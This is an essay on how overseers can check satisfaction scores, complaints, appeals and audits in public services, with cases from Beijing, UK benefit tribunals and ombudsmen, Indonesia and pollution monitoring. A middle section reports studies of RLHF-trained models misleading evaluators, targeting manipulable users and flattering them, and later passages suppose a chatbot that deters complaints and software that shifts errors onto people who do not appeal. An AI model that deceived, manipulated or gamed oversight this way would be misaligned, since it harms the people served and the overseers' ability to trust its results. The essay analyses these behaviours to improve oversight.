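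How far this applies to a public service depends on how much a bad rating could harm the user. A claimant who will need the same caseworker next month has a good reason to be generous, while someone renewing a passport has little to lose. Publishing only office-wide totals, and not showing staff the individual answers about them, should help people answer candidly.

### Beijing's 12345 hotline

Beijing has tied officials' careers to satisfaction on a very large scale. Residents call the 12345 hotline about anything from blocked drains to illegal building work, and since 2019 the city has ranked local offices and departments on response speed, resolution rate and satisfaction rate. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) describes monthly "honor lists" and "shame rolls". One bureau chief told the researchers that appearing on a shame roll for low satisfaction was a political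 failure.

The official figures have improved greatly. The table combines an undated Beijing Municipal Government report with two state media accounts, China Daily's *No delay on public complaints a hot topic for Beijing govt session* and CGTN (2026).

| Period | Resolved | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reform | 53% | 65% |
| End of 2019 | 75% | 87% |
| Later government report | 94% | 95% |
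| Reported in April 2026 | 97.3% | 97.7% |

CGTN applies the last pair of figures to all seven years of the system, but the figures in the earlier rows are so much lower that the last pair more likely describes a recent period.

At the end of 2019, the satisfaction rate was 12 percentage points above the resolution rate. If both rates cover the same people, at least 12 per cent of them were satisfied with a case that the city had not resolved. This isn't necessarily suspicious, since people often appreciate an official who turns up and explains why nothing can be done. But it means satisfaction could rise without the city fixing more problems.

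Some of the improvement is probably genuine. Li and colleagues cite municipal data in which the average time to resolve a complaint fell from over 20 days to under five. Among complaints that needed several agencies, the share resolved through joint work rose from 42 per cent in 2017 to 78 per cent in 2022. One district began inspecting air-conditioner drains in June so that fewer residents would need to call in July. However, most of the numbers come from the city government, which has an interest in the reform's success, and the researchers describe themselves as insiders.

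Li and colleagues report that the resolution rate had reached 97 per cent by the end of 2022, even though complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care flooded the hotline that autumn and local offices did not have the capacity to resolve them. An annual average could hide a few bad months, but a rate that high in such a year needs explaining. They argue that the rankings encourage quick fixes that close a case within the seven-day limit without addressing its cause. They base this on theory and on research elsewhere, and did not measure how often it happens.

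Local officials have a chance to influence residents' answers before the city surveys them. The office that handled the complaint phones the resident first and can file a recording of the resident expressing satisfaction. A hotline worker then calls with scripted questions about whether the office made contact, whether it solved the problem and how satisfied the resident is. The hotline call is a reasonable check on the local office because someone else makes it, but by then the office has spoken to the resident, knows their phone number and may be where they need help next time. The call is a much weaker check on the city as a whole, since the city both runs the hotline and takes credit for the score.

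Officials outside Beijing also face this pressure. Liu Zexing (2024), in a Chinese newspaper commentary, writes that some authorities demand high satisfaction even on requests that local staff cannot meet. In parts of western China, superiors name the three lowest-ranked units each month and make them explain themselves. Officials who can't solve a resident's problem can still try to get the resident to change their answer. These accounts show that officials have a motive and an opportunity to pressure callers, but not how often they do it.

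Figures from the southern city of Xiamen suggest that such a system can produce very little information. A bulletin from Xiamen's data bureau (2025) reports that 99.94 per cent of about 1.06 million ratings of the city's government services in the first quarter of 2025 were "very satisfied". The bureau classes about 38,000 of these ratings as not actively given. Only about 600 ratings fell below "very satisfied", so at least 37,000 of those not actively given must have been counted as "very satisfied".

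The bureau also ordered 118 checks on bad ratings, and in every case the rating was judged mistaken or malicious. But according to the same bulletin, some departments investigated carelessly and left the underlying problems unsolved. The bulletin also describes some people who only wanted advice and had no way to rate the answer they got. A few carried out a self-service transaction at another department just to leave a bad rating there, and an overseer would learn more from those few than from the million top marks.

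China's central government has recognised part of the problem. In June 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) told local governments not to set unrealistic hotline targets or chase rankings for their own sake. It also encouraged automated follow-up calls, which the Beijing Municipal Government (2024) was already piloting. Using a recorded voice to ask every resident the same question prevents coaxing by hotline staff, but the local office can still phone residents beforehand. An article on People's Daily Online criticises places that score whether staff handled each case well but not whether similar problems become less common. Counting repeat problems would be a better test, as long as officials don't discourage people from calling.

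### AI systems trained on approval

Developers commonly train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. This is much like rewarding an office for satisfaction, but the training process can test many more ways of pleasing people.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then asked people with limited time to judge the results. Evaluators approved more answers after the models were trained, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

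The researchers also trained models that were rewarded only for correct answers. Correctness increased, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, these models had learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it convincingly, so evaluators often chose "unsure". This matters to an overseer as much as the main result, because a service that has truly improved may raise satisfaction less than one that has only become more persuasive.

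Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad answers helped in some settings but backfired in others.

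Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. If 2 per cent of a chatbot's conversations are manipulative, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them. The reviewer would need to read about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognise it as manipulative. The average satisfaction score would not reveal the problem, because the manipulated users are among the satisfied ones.

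Both experiments used models that are now old, and Williams and Carroll's users were not real people. But a similar problem soon appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in routine tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

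Later research helps explain why ratings did not reveal the problem. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

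In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over decisions they should make themselves. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential for these harms. The users may have got what they wanted at the time, so approval is a poor guide to whether a conversation left them better off.

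Developers can also train models specifically to persuade. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Specialised training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and instructions alone by as much as 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A benefits office's chatbot would similarly improve its rating if it persuaded a claimant that a wrong refusal was fair.

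### How easily a capable optimizer can move the score

A capable optimizer can influence a satisfaction score more easily than any other measure an overseer might use. It usually has access to the questions, takes part in the conversation that people are rating, and may choose when to ask. Human staff can have these advantages too, but they get tired and embarrassed, and they can't tailor their manner to thousands of people a day, which software can do at almost no extra cost.

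A rise in satisfaction is weak evidence of either better service or gaming. A rise is likely both if the service has improved and if a competent optimizer has gamed the score, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 unless overseers know more about how it happened.

A satisfaction score is more useful when an outside body runs the survey. That body should draw its sample from everyone who contacted the service, wait until people know the outcome, and keep individual answers confidential. It should also ask factual questions, such as whether the payment has arrived, because flattery and shifting standards affect these answers less than they affect ratings.

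These precautions deal with selective surveys and convenient timing, but they can't help when a claimant accepts a wrong decision because a chatbot explained it kindly. That claimant will honestly tell the outside surveyor they are satisfied too, and an overseer will only discover the mistake by having someone decide the case again.

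## Complaints and appeals as a check on satisfaction

Some claimants can already appeal to a tribunal, which decides their case again. Others complain to the office and then, if they don't like its answer, to an ombudsman, an outside official who investigates complaints about public bodies. If satisfaction with a service rises while its complaints or appeals get worse, an overseer has reason to doubt the satisfaction score.

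Complaints are useful because they come mostly from the people a service has treated worst, whose experience is hard to see in an average. Suppose the benefits office decides 10,000 claims in a quarter, and the number of people it wrongly refuses doubles from 300 to 600. Even if all 300 extra people would otherwise have been satisfied, the satisfaction score falls by only 3 points, and a friendlier phone manner towards everyone else could make up the loss. But if wrongly refused claimants complain at the same rate as before, the number of complaints from them doubles.

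In an appeal, a tribunal decides afresh whether the claimant meets the rules, so it doesn't matter how kindly a chatbot explained the refusal. The main weakness of this check is that the explanation can still affect whether the claimant appeals.

### Why complaints can rise when a service has not got worse

People complain more when complaining gets easier. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, cite a study in which reports to the city of Boston rose by 33 per cent after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services. That increase does not show that Boston's streets got a third worse. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman now has an AI assistant that explains how to make a complaint, according to the ombudsman's *Introducing the new virtual assistant*.

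New rights also lead to more complaints and appeals. The Renters' Rights Act gives tenants in England new rights against private landlords, and its main changes took effect in May 2026. If more tenants go to a tribunal this winter, the law will be part of the reason, however landlords have behaved.

*Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025), a briefing from PHSO, the ombudsman for the health service and central government, reports that the number of complaints considered rose by between 16 and 42 per cent in two years at six UK ombudsmen. It suggests strained services, greater public awareness and complainants' use of AI as causes. Only the first would mean that services had got worse, and PHSO accepts that nobody yet understands the causes well.

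The evidence on AI is recent. Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for surges in demand on government services that officials or a reputable outside source had attributed to the public's use of AI. They found 84 in 11 jurisdictions, and government officials made the attribution in 58 of them. In 87 per cent of the cases, people were using AI to write legally sophisticated text cheaply, and they nearly always handled the rest themselves. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, blame AI for most of a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

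These attributions are mostly the opinions of people inside the affected bodies, and an agency facing more complaints may rather blame chatbots than its own decisions. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claims, and they think they have missed cases because officials can recognise an AI-written letter much more easily than an AI-completed form.

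Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54 per cent in 2025. An overseer in 2026 can't tell from the count alone how much of the rise is the institutions' fault, though a rise that large would once have been alarming.

When complaining gets easier, more people with trivial grievances complain, but so do people with serious ones who could not previously have written a persuasive letter. If the second group is large, complaints may become a better guide to who has received bad service, even though the total becomes harder to compare with earlier years. One hint comes from the German courts, where claimants now contest refusals more often and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chance of success has increased.

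### Three uphold rates from one set of complaints

An overseer who distrusts the complaint count can check what share of complaints an investigator found justified. The English figures show how much that share depends on the denominator. The table combines LGSCO's *Annual Review of Local Government Complaints 2024-25* (2025) with the next year's figures from Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services*, with percentages calculated from the counts.

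| | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 20,773 | 27,625 | +33% |
| Complaints decided | 19,660 | 22,006 | +12% |
| Complaints investigated | 4,298 | 4,335 | +1% |
| Complaints upheld | 3,552 | 3,707 | +4% |
| Uphold rate, of those received | 17.1% | 13.4% | Down 3.7 points |
| Uphold rate, of those decided | 18.1% | 16.8% | Down 1.2 points |
| Uphold rate, of those investigated | 82.6% | 85.5% | Up 2.9 points |

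The ombudsman upheld only 13 per cent of the complaints it received, and that rate is falling, but it found fault in 86 per cent of its investigations, and that rate is rising. A council's press officer and a campaigner against the council could therefore each cite a true figure that suits their case.

The 13 per cent is too low to be a fair measure, because LGSCO received about 5,600 more complaints than it decided that year and will uphold some of those still waiting. The 17 per cent avoids this problem by counting only decided complaints, but LGSCO rejected many of these without looking into what the council did, for example because the person had not yet complained to the council or the law barred an investigation.

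The 86 per cent covers only the cases that LGSCO chose to investigate after an initial assessment, so it depends on how LGSCO chooses. It also includes cases where the council had already offered a suitable remedy. *The annual review* for 2024-25 shows the effect of selection. LGSCO investigated 47 per cent of the education complaints it decided and upheld 94 per cent of those. In benefits and tax it investigated 10 per cent and upheld 83 per cent. As a share of all complaints decided, the uphold rates are much further apart, at 44 per cent for education and 8 per cent for benefits and tax. Benefit disputes often belong to a tribunal, so this doesn't mean that education complaints are five times as likely to have merit.

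Scotland's ombudsman is a more extreme case. SPSO's *2025-26 Complaints statistics* gives an uphold rate of 81 per cent, close to the English one, but that rate covers only the 163 complaints the ombudsman investigated. It closed 6,075 complaints in total, so it fully or partly upheld about 2 per cent of them.

Comparisons over time are just as difficult. LGSCO upheld 51 per cent of the complaints it investigated in 2015-16 and 54 per cent the year after, according to The MJ, a local government magazine. Local Government Lawyer reported rates of 66 per cent in 2021-22 and 74 per cent in 2022-23, and the rate is now 86 per cent. LGSCO changed how it investigates in 2022-23 and warns on its *Cornwall Council* page that this contributed to the increase, though councils may also have got worse over that decade. It advises comparing a council with the average rather than with its own past. Cornwall's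 rate of 77 per cent, for example, was close to the 79 per cent average for similar authorities.

The number of LGSCO investigations hardly changed between 2021-22 (4,253, counted on a slightly wider basis than in later years) and 2025-26 (4,335), although complaints received rose by about 63 per cent. Staffing most likely limits how many LGSCO can do. If so, more complaints let it pick stronger cases, and the uphold rate rises even if councils behave as before. LGSCO also can't uphold more complaints than it investigates, about 4,300 a year, however badly councils perform.

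The figure most directly related to service quality is the number of upheld complaints per resident or, better, per service user. LGSCO put it at 6.2 per 100,000 residents in 2024-25. Unfounded complaints don't affect this figure, so a council can't lower it by attracting more of them. Nationally, upheld complaints rose by 4 per cent last year, far less than the 33 per cent rise in complaints received. Because of the ceiling, though, services may have declined more than the 4 per cent rise suggests.

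In LGSCO's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*, the ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, nevertheless reads the 33 per cent as a sign of failing services. Complaints rose in every service area, which she takes as evidence of a wider crisis of confidence, but widespread use of chatbots to write complaints would also have this effect. LGSCO could learn more by fully investigating a random sample of a few hundred complaints that it would normally close. If these had as much merit as such complaints did in earlier years, weak AI-written complaints would be unlikely to explain the growth.

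LGSCO also reports a 20 per cent rise in cases where the council had already dealt with the complaint properly, and sees this as a sign that councils are handling complaints better. But LGSCO decided 12 per cent more complaints overall, which accounts for more than half of the rise.

Uphold rates leave out people who never complain. LGSCO's *Ombudsman calls for reform of adult care complaints in annual review* estimates that people who arrange their own care make up 23 per cent of care users, but the ombudsman receives disproportionately few complaints from them. Their low share of complaints does not show that their care is better.

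### Appeals against British benefit decisions

A tribunal is a stronger check than an ombudsman's assessment because it must decide every valid appeal that reaches a hearing, not just the most promising. In April to June 2026, the tribunal that hears British benefit disputes received 46,000 appeals, up 55 per cent on a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). It settled 31,000, about 20,000 of them at a hearing. Claimants won 60 per cent of those hearings, the same as a year earlier. They won 67 per cent of hearings about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of long-term disability.

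*Personal Independence Payment* (2026) is published by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit. Of the 3.6 million initial decisions that DWP made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025, claimants had appealed against 7 per cent by March 2026, and tribunals had overturned 3 per cent. The 67 per cent figure should therefore not be read as the share of all PIP decisions that are wrong.

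The 3 per cent is too low as an error rate. Before appealing, a claimant must ask DWP to look at the decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. Claimants did this for 20 per cent of the decisions, and DWP changed the award in 16 per cent of the reconsiderations it completed. It also conceded 19 per cent of appeals before the hearing. Together with the tribunal's rulings, these changes affected roughly 7 or 8 per cent of all initial decisions, though this counts some people twice. The other four-fifths of claimants never asked for reconsideration. Many had received what they wanted, but nobody knows how many gave up without getting it.

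The surge in appeals is not good evidence that decisions have got worse. PIP appeals rose by 52 per cent, but in the quarter to April 2026 DWP completed 42 per cent more PIP reconsiderations than a year before. If the same share of people appealed afterwards, that alone would account for most of the increase. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* page, the government says that since October 2025 DWP has cleared more reconsiderations than it received, and that this coincided with an increase in decision-making staff. One result of the faster clearance was a longer queue at the tribunal.

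This explanation is incomplete. The share of new PIP claims that led to an award fell from 43 to 37 per cent over the year, while the number of claims cleared rose by 9 per cent, so refusals increased by about a fifth. An overseer would want to know whether those extra refusals were right. Appeals about Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, also rose by 48 per cent, which a queue of PIP cases can't explain.

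The steady overturn rate is not yet enough to explain the surge in appeals. Cases that the tribunal closed in April to June were on average 37 weeks old, so most of the appeals in the surge have not reached a hearing. As the tribunal gets to them, the overturn rate should fall if AI has produced many hopeless appeals, and hold steady or rise if DWP has been wrongly refusing more people.

In a survey of 9,029 people by the polling company Ipsos, DWP (2025) found that 87 per cent were satisfied with its services in the year to March 2025, as were 81 per cent of PIP claimants. DWP can score this well while losing two-thirds of PIP hearings because tribunals overturn only a small share of all PIP decisions. About 1,000 PIP claimants answered the question, which gives a margin of error of at least 2.4 points. The score would not have visibly changed even if every claimant who eventually won at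 a tribunal had been dissatisfied.

The survey may also miss many of these people. Ipsos samples claimants who recently made a new claim, reported a change in their circumstances or attended a jobcentre appointment. Disputing a decision doesn't qualify someone for the sample. The survey year also ended before the surge in appeals began, so the two sets of figures can't show whether satisfaction rose while appeals got worse.

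### How a department can weaken the check

Mandatory reconsideration lets DWP correct a mistake in weeks instead of making the claimant wait for a hearing, but it also gives the department control of the only route to the tribunal.

According to The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target' to reject 80%*, a freedom of information request in 2017 revealed that one performance indicator for the DWP staff who did this work was "80 per cent of the original decisions are to be upheld". Henry Brooke, a former judge, called it an outrageous interference with the rule of law. Such a measure gives staff a reason to confirm a doubtful refusal, and a claimant who has been refused twice may well give up.

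DWP replied that it used its performance measures strictly to assess the accuracy of the original decisions. Such an indicator could do that, since a high share of decisions should be confirmed if the original decision-makers were careful. But in its answer to the information request, DWP also said that it used the target to monitor reconsideration performance, and the staff who reconsider decisions control how many are confirmed.

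The department also said that PIP was not subject to the target and that, in the vast majority of cases where staff changed a decision, the claimant had supplied more evidence. The first point carries some weight, because reconsideration succeeded for only 18 per cent of PIP claimants at the time, against 65 per cent at a tribunal, so low success rates existed without any target. For the benefits that the target did cover, staff confirmed 87 per cent of decisions in 2016-17, well above the 80 per cent that managers expected. Staff may have confirmed extra decisions to be sure of meeting the target, or the target may have made no difference.

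New evidence affects how any overturn rate should be read, because a decision can be reasonable given the file and still deny someone money they are entitled to if the file lacks a doctor's letter. Whether this counts as the office's failure depends partly on whether it should have asked for the letter. In 2019 DWP began contacting some PIP claimants during reconsideration to collect further evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 per cent that January to 39 per cent in December. This supports DWP's claim that evidence drives the changes, but it also shows that the department could find many more justified claims when it sought more evidence. In the quarter to April 2026 the share was 26 per cent.

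Neither the number of appeals nor the overturn rate can be used as an error rate. Suppose the benefits office refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 300 people appeal, of whom 200 were wrongly refused. If the tribunal decides every appeal correctly, it overturns 67 per cent of them, although only 10 per cent of all refusals were wrong. The other 800 wrong refusals remain in place.

| What the office does | Appeals heard | Appeals won | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals left uncorrected |
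|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 200 | 67% | 800 |
| Adds a hurdle that halves appeals | 150 | 100 | 67% | 900 |
| Gives way in 100 strong cases before the hearing | 200 | 100 | 50% | 800 |
| Makes half as many wrong refusals | 200 | 100 | 50% | 400 |

With the hurdle in place, the office can report that it receives half as many appeals and loses half as many. The overturn rate stays at 67 per cent because the hurdle deters people with strong and weak cases equally. The office makes as many mistakes as before but corrects fewer of them.

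The last two rows would look identical in the tribunal's statistics, even though the office has halved its errors in one and has only learned to spot and concede the appeals it would lose in the other. Conceding early still helps those 100 people, who get their money sooner, but an overseer should want conceded appeals published beside the overturn rate to tell the two cases apart. DWP publishes them, and its rate of conceding appeals against initial PIP decisions fell from 37 per cent in 2020-21 to 17 per cent in 2024-25.

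Hurdles to appealing can hide mistakes even when nobody intends them to. In April to June 2026, the immigration tribunal struck out 17 per cent of the appeals it closed because the appeal fee had not been paid, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. Some of those appeals may have been hopeless, but judges found for the appellant in 38 per cent of the cases they decided.

AI-written complaints will give governments a respectable reason to add more hurdles. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already done so in 14 of their 84 cases. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block submissions to a public consultation, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests. Such measures are quick and usually reduce demand. They also disproportionately deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers, so the remaining complaints give an overseer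 less information about the people the service is most likely to fail.

### Deciding a random sample again

All of these problems arise because the claimant has to start the process. An overseer can avoid them by choosing decisions at random and having someone independent decide them again, whether or not anybody complained.

In the example, suppose outside reviewers redo 400 of the 10,000 refusals, a third more cases than the tribunal heard. They should find about 40 errors, a rate of 10 per cent with a standard error of 1.5 points. They should still find about 40 after the office adds its hurdle. If the office has instead halved its errors, they should find about 21, and a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance. To detect a smaller fall, from 10 to 8 per cent, the reviewers would need about 1,600 cases in each period.

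The reviewers should be able to contact the claimant as well as read the office's file, because if the office never asked for a medical letter, a review of the file alone will confirm the refusal. They can then record separately whether the refusal was wrong on the evidence the office had, and whether it was wrong once the missing evidence arrived. Comparing the two counts would measure the effect of new evidence and so answer DWP's objection about it.

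Competent people also disagree about borderline cases. To measure how often, two reviewers could independently decide some of the same cases without seeing the original result. If an office differs from a reviewer no more often than the reviewers differ from each other, it may be about as accurate as they are.

The sample should include awards as well as refusals. Otherwise the office could eliminate wrong refusals by paying everyone who applied. It should also include abandoned claims, since an office can reduce refusals by making its form so long that some applicants give up.

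### How far to trust a rise or a fall

In 2026, a rise in the number of complaints is weak evidence against a rising satisfaction score. AI tools that make complaining easier, new rights or a cleared backlog can each increase complaints, so a rise is probably only slightly more likely when the score is misleading than when it is accurate. A rise in upheld complaints per user, or in successful appeals per decision, is stronger evidence, as long as the ombudsman or tribunal has enough staff to keep up. Even then, the cause may be an honest failure, such as a shortage of trained caseworkers, rather than gaming, and an overseer would need to examine the cases to tell which.

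Falling complaints are harder to interpret, and they are least reassuring when a capable optimizer runs the complaint channel. A benefits office might use a chatbot to receive complaints and reward it for each one it closes without passing it to a person. Without hiding the complaint form, the chatbot can deter claimants by apologising, mentioning that a formal complaint takes several months and asking whether they still want to go ahead. Complaints would fall and satisfaction might well rise, so the two measures would agree even though the service had not improved.

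If a developer penalised decision-making software for lost appeals, the software might learn which claimants tend to appeal and decide their cases more accurately. Appeals and the overturn rate would both fall, but the errors would shift onto people who don't contest decisions. Even an honest tribunal would never see those errors. Reviewers who drew their sample after the decisions were final would see them, because the software could not predict which cases they would pick.

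## Inspections and direct measurement by outsiders

An outside measurement does not rely on the office's records, whereas reviewers who decide a claim again start from the office's file, even if they go on to contact the claimant. If the benefits office reports that it answers 90 per cent of calls within five minutes, an outsider can ring it 400 times and time each answer, and staff cannot change that result by editing the telephone log.

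Reading an agency's own log more carefully is a poor substitute for independent measurement. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audited the body that monitors air quality around San Francisco and picked about 20 data points for detailed review. That body submits roughly 446,000 data points on fine particles alone in the three years such an audit covers, according to *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), a report by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. Even reading all of them would not show what the air was like on days when the monitors were off.

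### Four kinds of outside check

Inspectors can announce a visit or arrive without warning. Test callers pose as ordinary users, by phone or at a counter, and record what happens. Remote sensing means measuring from a distance, usually by satellite.

| Check | Cost | Coverage | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced inspection | High, because trained staff have to travel | Few sites, but almost any aspect of the service | Complete, so the office can prepare |
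| Unannounced inspection | Slightly higher, because some trips are wasted | Few sites, and key staff may be away | Low, until the first office warns the others |
| Test callers | Low per call | Many contacts, but only what a caller can notice | Low, if the calls resemble everyone else's |
| Remote sensing | Low per place once a satellite is in orbit | Very wide, but only for things visible from above | Often high, but hard to exploit |

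Announcing an inspection can remove most of its value as a test for gaming. Suppose honest offices fail 5 per cent of inspections, announced or not, while gaming offices fail 10 per cent of announced inspections and 70 per cent of unannounced ones. A gaming office is then twice as likely as an honest one to fail an announced inspection, but 14 times as likely to fail an unannounced one. An announced visit still shows what an office can do at its best. An office that can't answer the phone promptly even with inspectors in the room probably needs more staff.

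Test calls are a cheap way to check waiting times. If 90 per cent of 400 calls made at random times are answered within the target time, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Callers can also ask general questions and compare the answers with the rules. They can't easily check whether the office decides claims correctly, because they would have to submit false ones.

### Digging up village roads in Indonesia

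Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested audits and citizen oversight in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800. The villagers running a project had to account for all the money, so any theft had to be hidden in their accounts.

Once a road was finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along it. They measured the layers and calculated how much material the road contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village had reported. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals any, so the team also built four short test roads from known quantities of material to measure how much the engineers would miss. After this correction, about 24 per cent of spending was missing on average.

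Villages had reported almost exactly the right prices, so an auditor who compared receipts with local prices would have found nothing wrong. Nearly all the missing money was in overstated quantities, such as rock that was recorded as bought but wasn't in the road. Villagers couldn't prepare for the engineers' survey because nobody mentioned it until the engineers arrived.

Before construction began, Olken told 283 of the villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Missing spending fell from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent, although the size of the fall is uncertain and one version of the analysis puts it at 4.8 points. Spending improved even though people often considered the audit agency itself corrupt, as J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* points out. Villages that auditors visited during construction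 did no better than those they visited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' advice. The officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check.

Citizen oversight had less effect. In some villages Olken sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others he added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, but neither approach reduced missing spending by more than about 3 percentage points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points. Workers had a reason to check their own pay, but nobody had much reason to check the quantity of rock, and materials made up most of the cost.

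The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools distributed them, by 5 to 9 percentage points. Where neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending did not fall, but the comments were more favourable. The engineers' samples showed that these villages had lost more money than those with less favourable comments. Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness when the office being rated chooses whom to ask.

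*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that citizen participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in villages where an audit was coming. Villagers may have left the checking to the auditors, in which case inspections can partly displace the citizen oversight they are meant to supplement.

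### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indonesian auditors worked for the government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state regulator changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants.

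For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' pollution readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, plants paid auditors an average of about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. For the lower fee, some auditors were probably not taking the samples. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, but the engineers found on their visits that 59 per cent did. So at most 44 per cent of the plants that auditors passed were within the limit.

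The engineers' readings also showed that most of the bunching just below the particulate limit came from false reports, rather than from plants cleaning up just enough to comply. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings fell in that range. The auditors' figures alone could not have distinguished between the two explanations.

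Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollutant was within its limit. Firms that audited plants under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the change can't be due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Some false reporting continued, since auditors placed 39 per cent of plants under the new rules just below the particulate limit, while the engineers placed only 14 per cent there.

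About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

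Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The repeat measurements probably mattered too. One team could audit up to 15 plants. If each plant had a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, a team that falsified readings at all 15 would escape detection only about 4 per cent of the time.

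Chinese city officials reported their own pollution readings to the central government until it introduced monitors that report automatically, starting in 2014. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each city's switch. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The air is unlikely to have become dirtier just as each city switched, so officials had probably been under-reporting. The increase was larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. New instruments might read higher than old ones even with honest operators, but that wouldn't obviously explain the larger increase in poorer cities.

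The false figures probably affected what people did to protect themselves. Greenstone and colleagues found that people searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation.

Automation did not solve the problem permanently. ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a set of slides on newer research into Chinese pollution control, describes how collusive ties formed after a later reform and under-reporting followed. Olken warned of a similar risk in Indonesia, where villages and auditors might find it easier to arrange bribes if they met repeatedly. An overseer can reduce this risk by rotating auditors, and should keep checking a sample of their work.

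### American air on days without monitoring

Accurate readings can still mislead if people know when the monitor is running. Many American monitors measured airborne particles only one day in six, on dates the EPA published a year ahead. If an area's readings were too high, the state had to impose costly controls on industry there.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 sites that were monitored once every six days. Aerosol, the particles that scatter and absorb sunlight, was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored days. Weather does not follow a six-day cycle, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

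Several other comparisons support the view that people were responding to the schedule:

- Zou found no such cycle around sites that measured every day.
- There was also none around monitors that followed the same calendar for pollutants with no legal air-quality standard.
- At 490 sites that closed, the gap disappeared afterwards. Pollution rose on what had been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others, so people had been holding it down on those days rather than moving it to the rest of the week.

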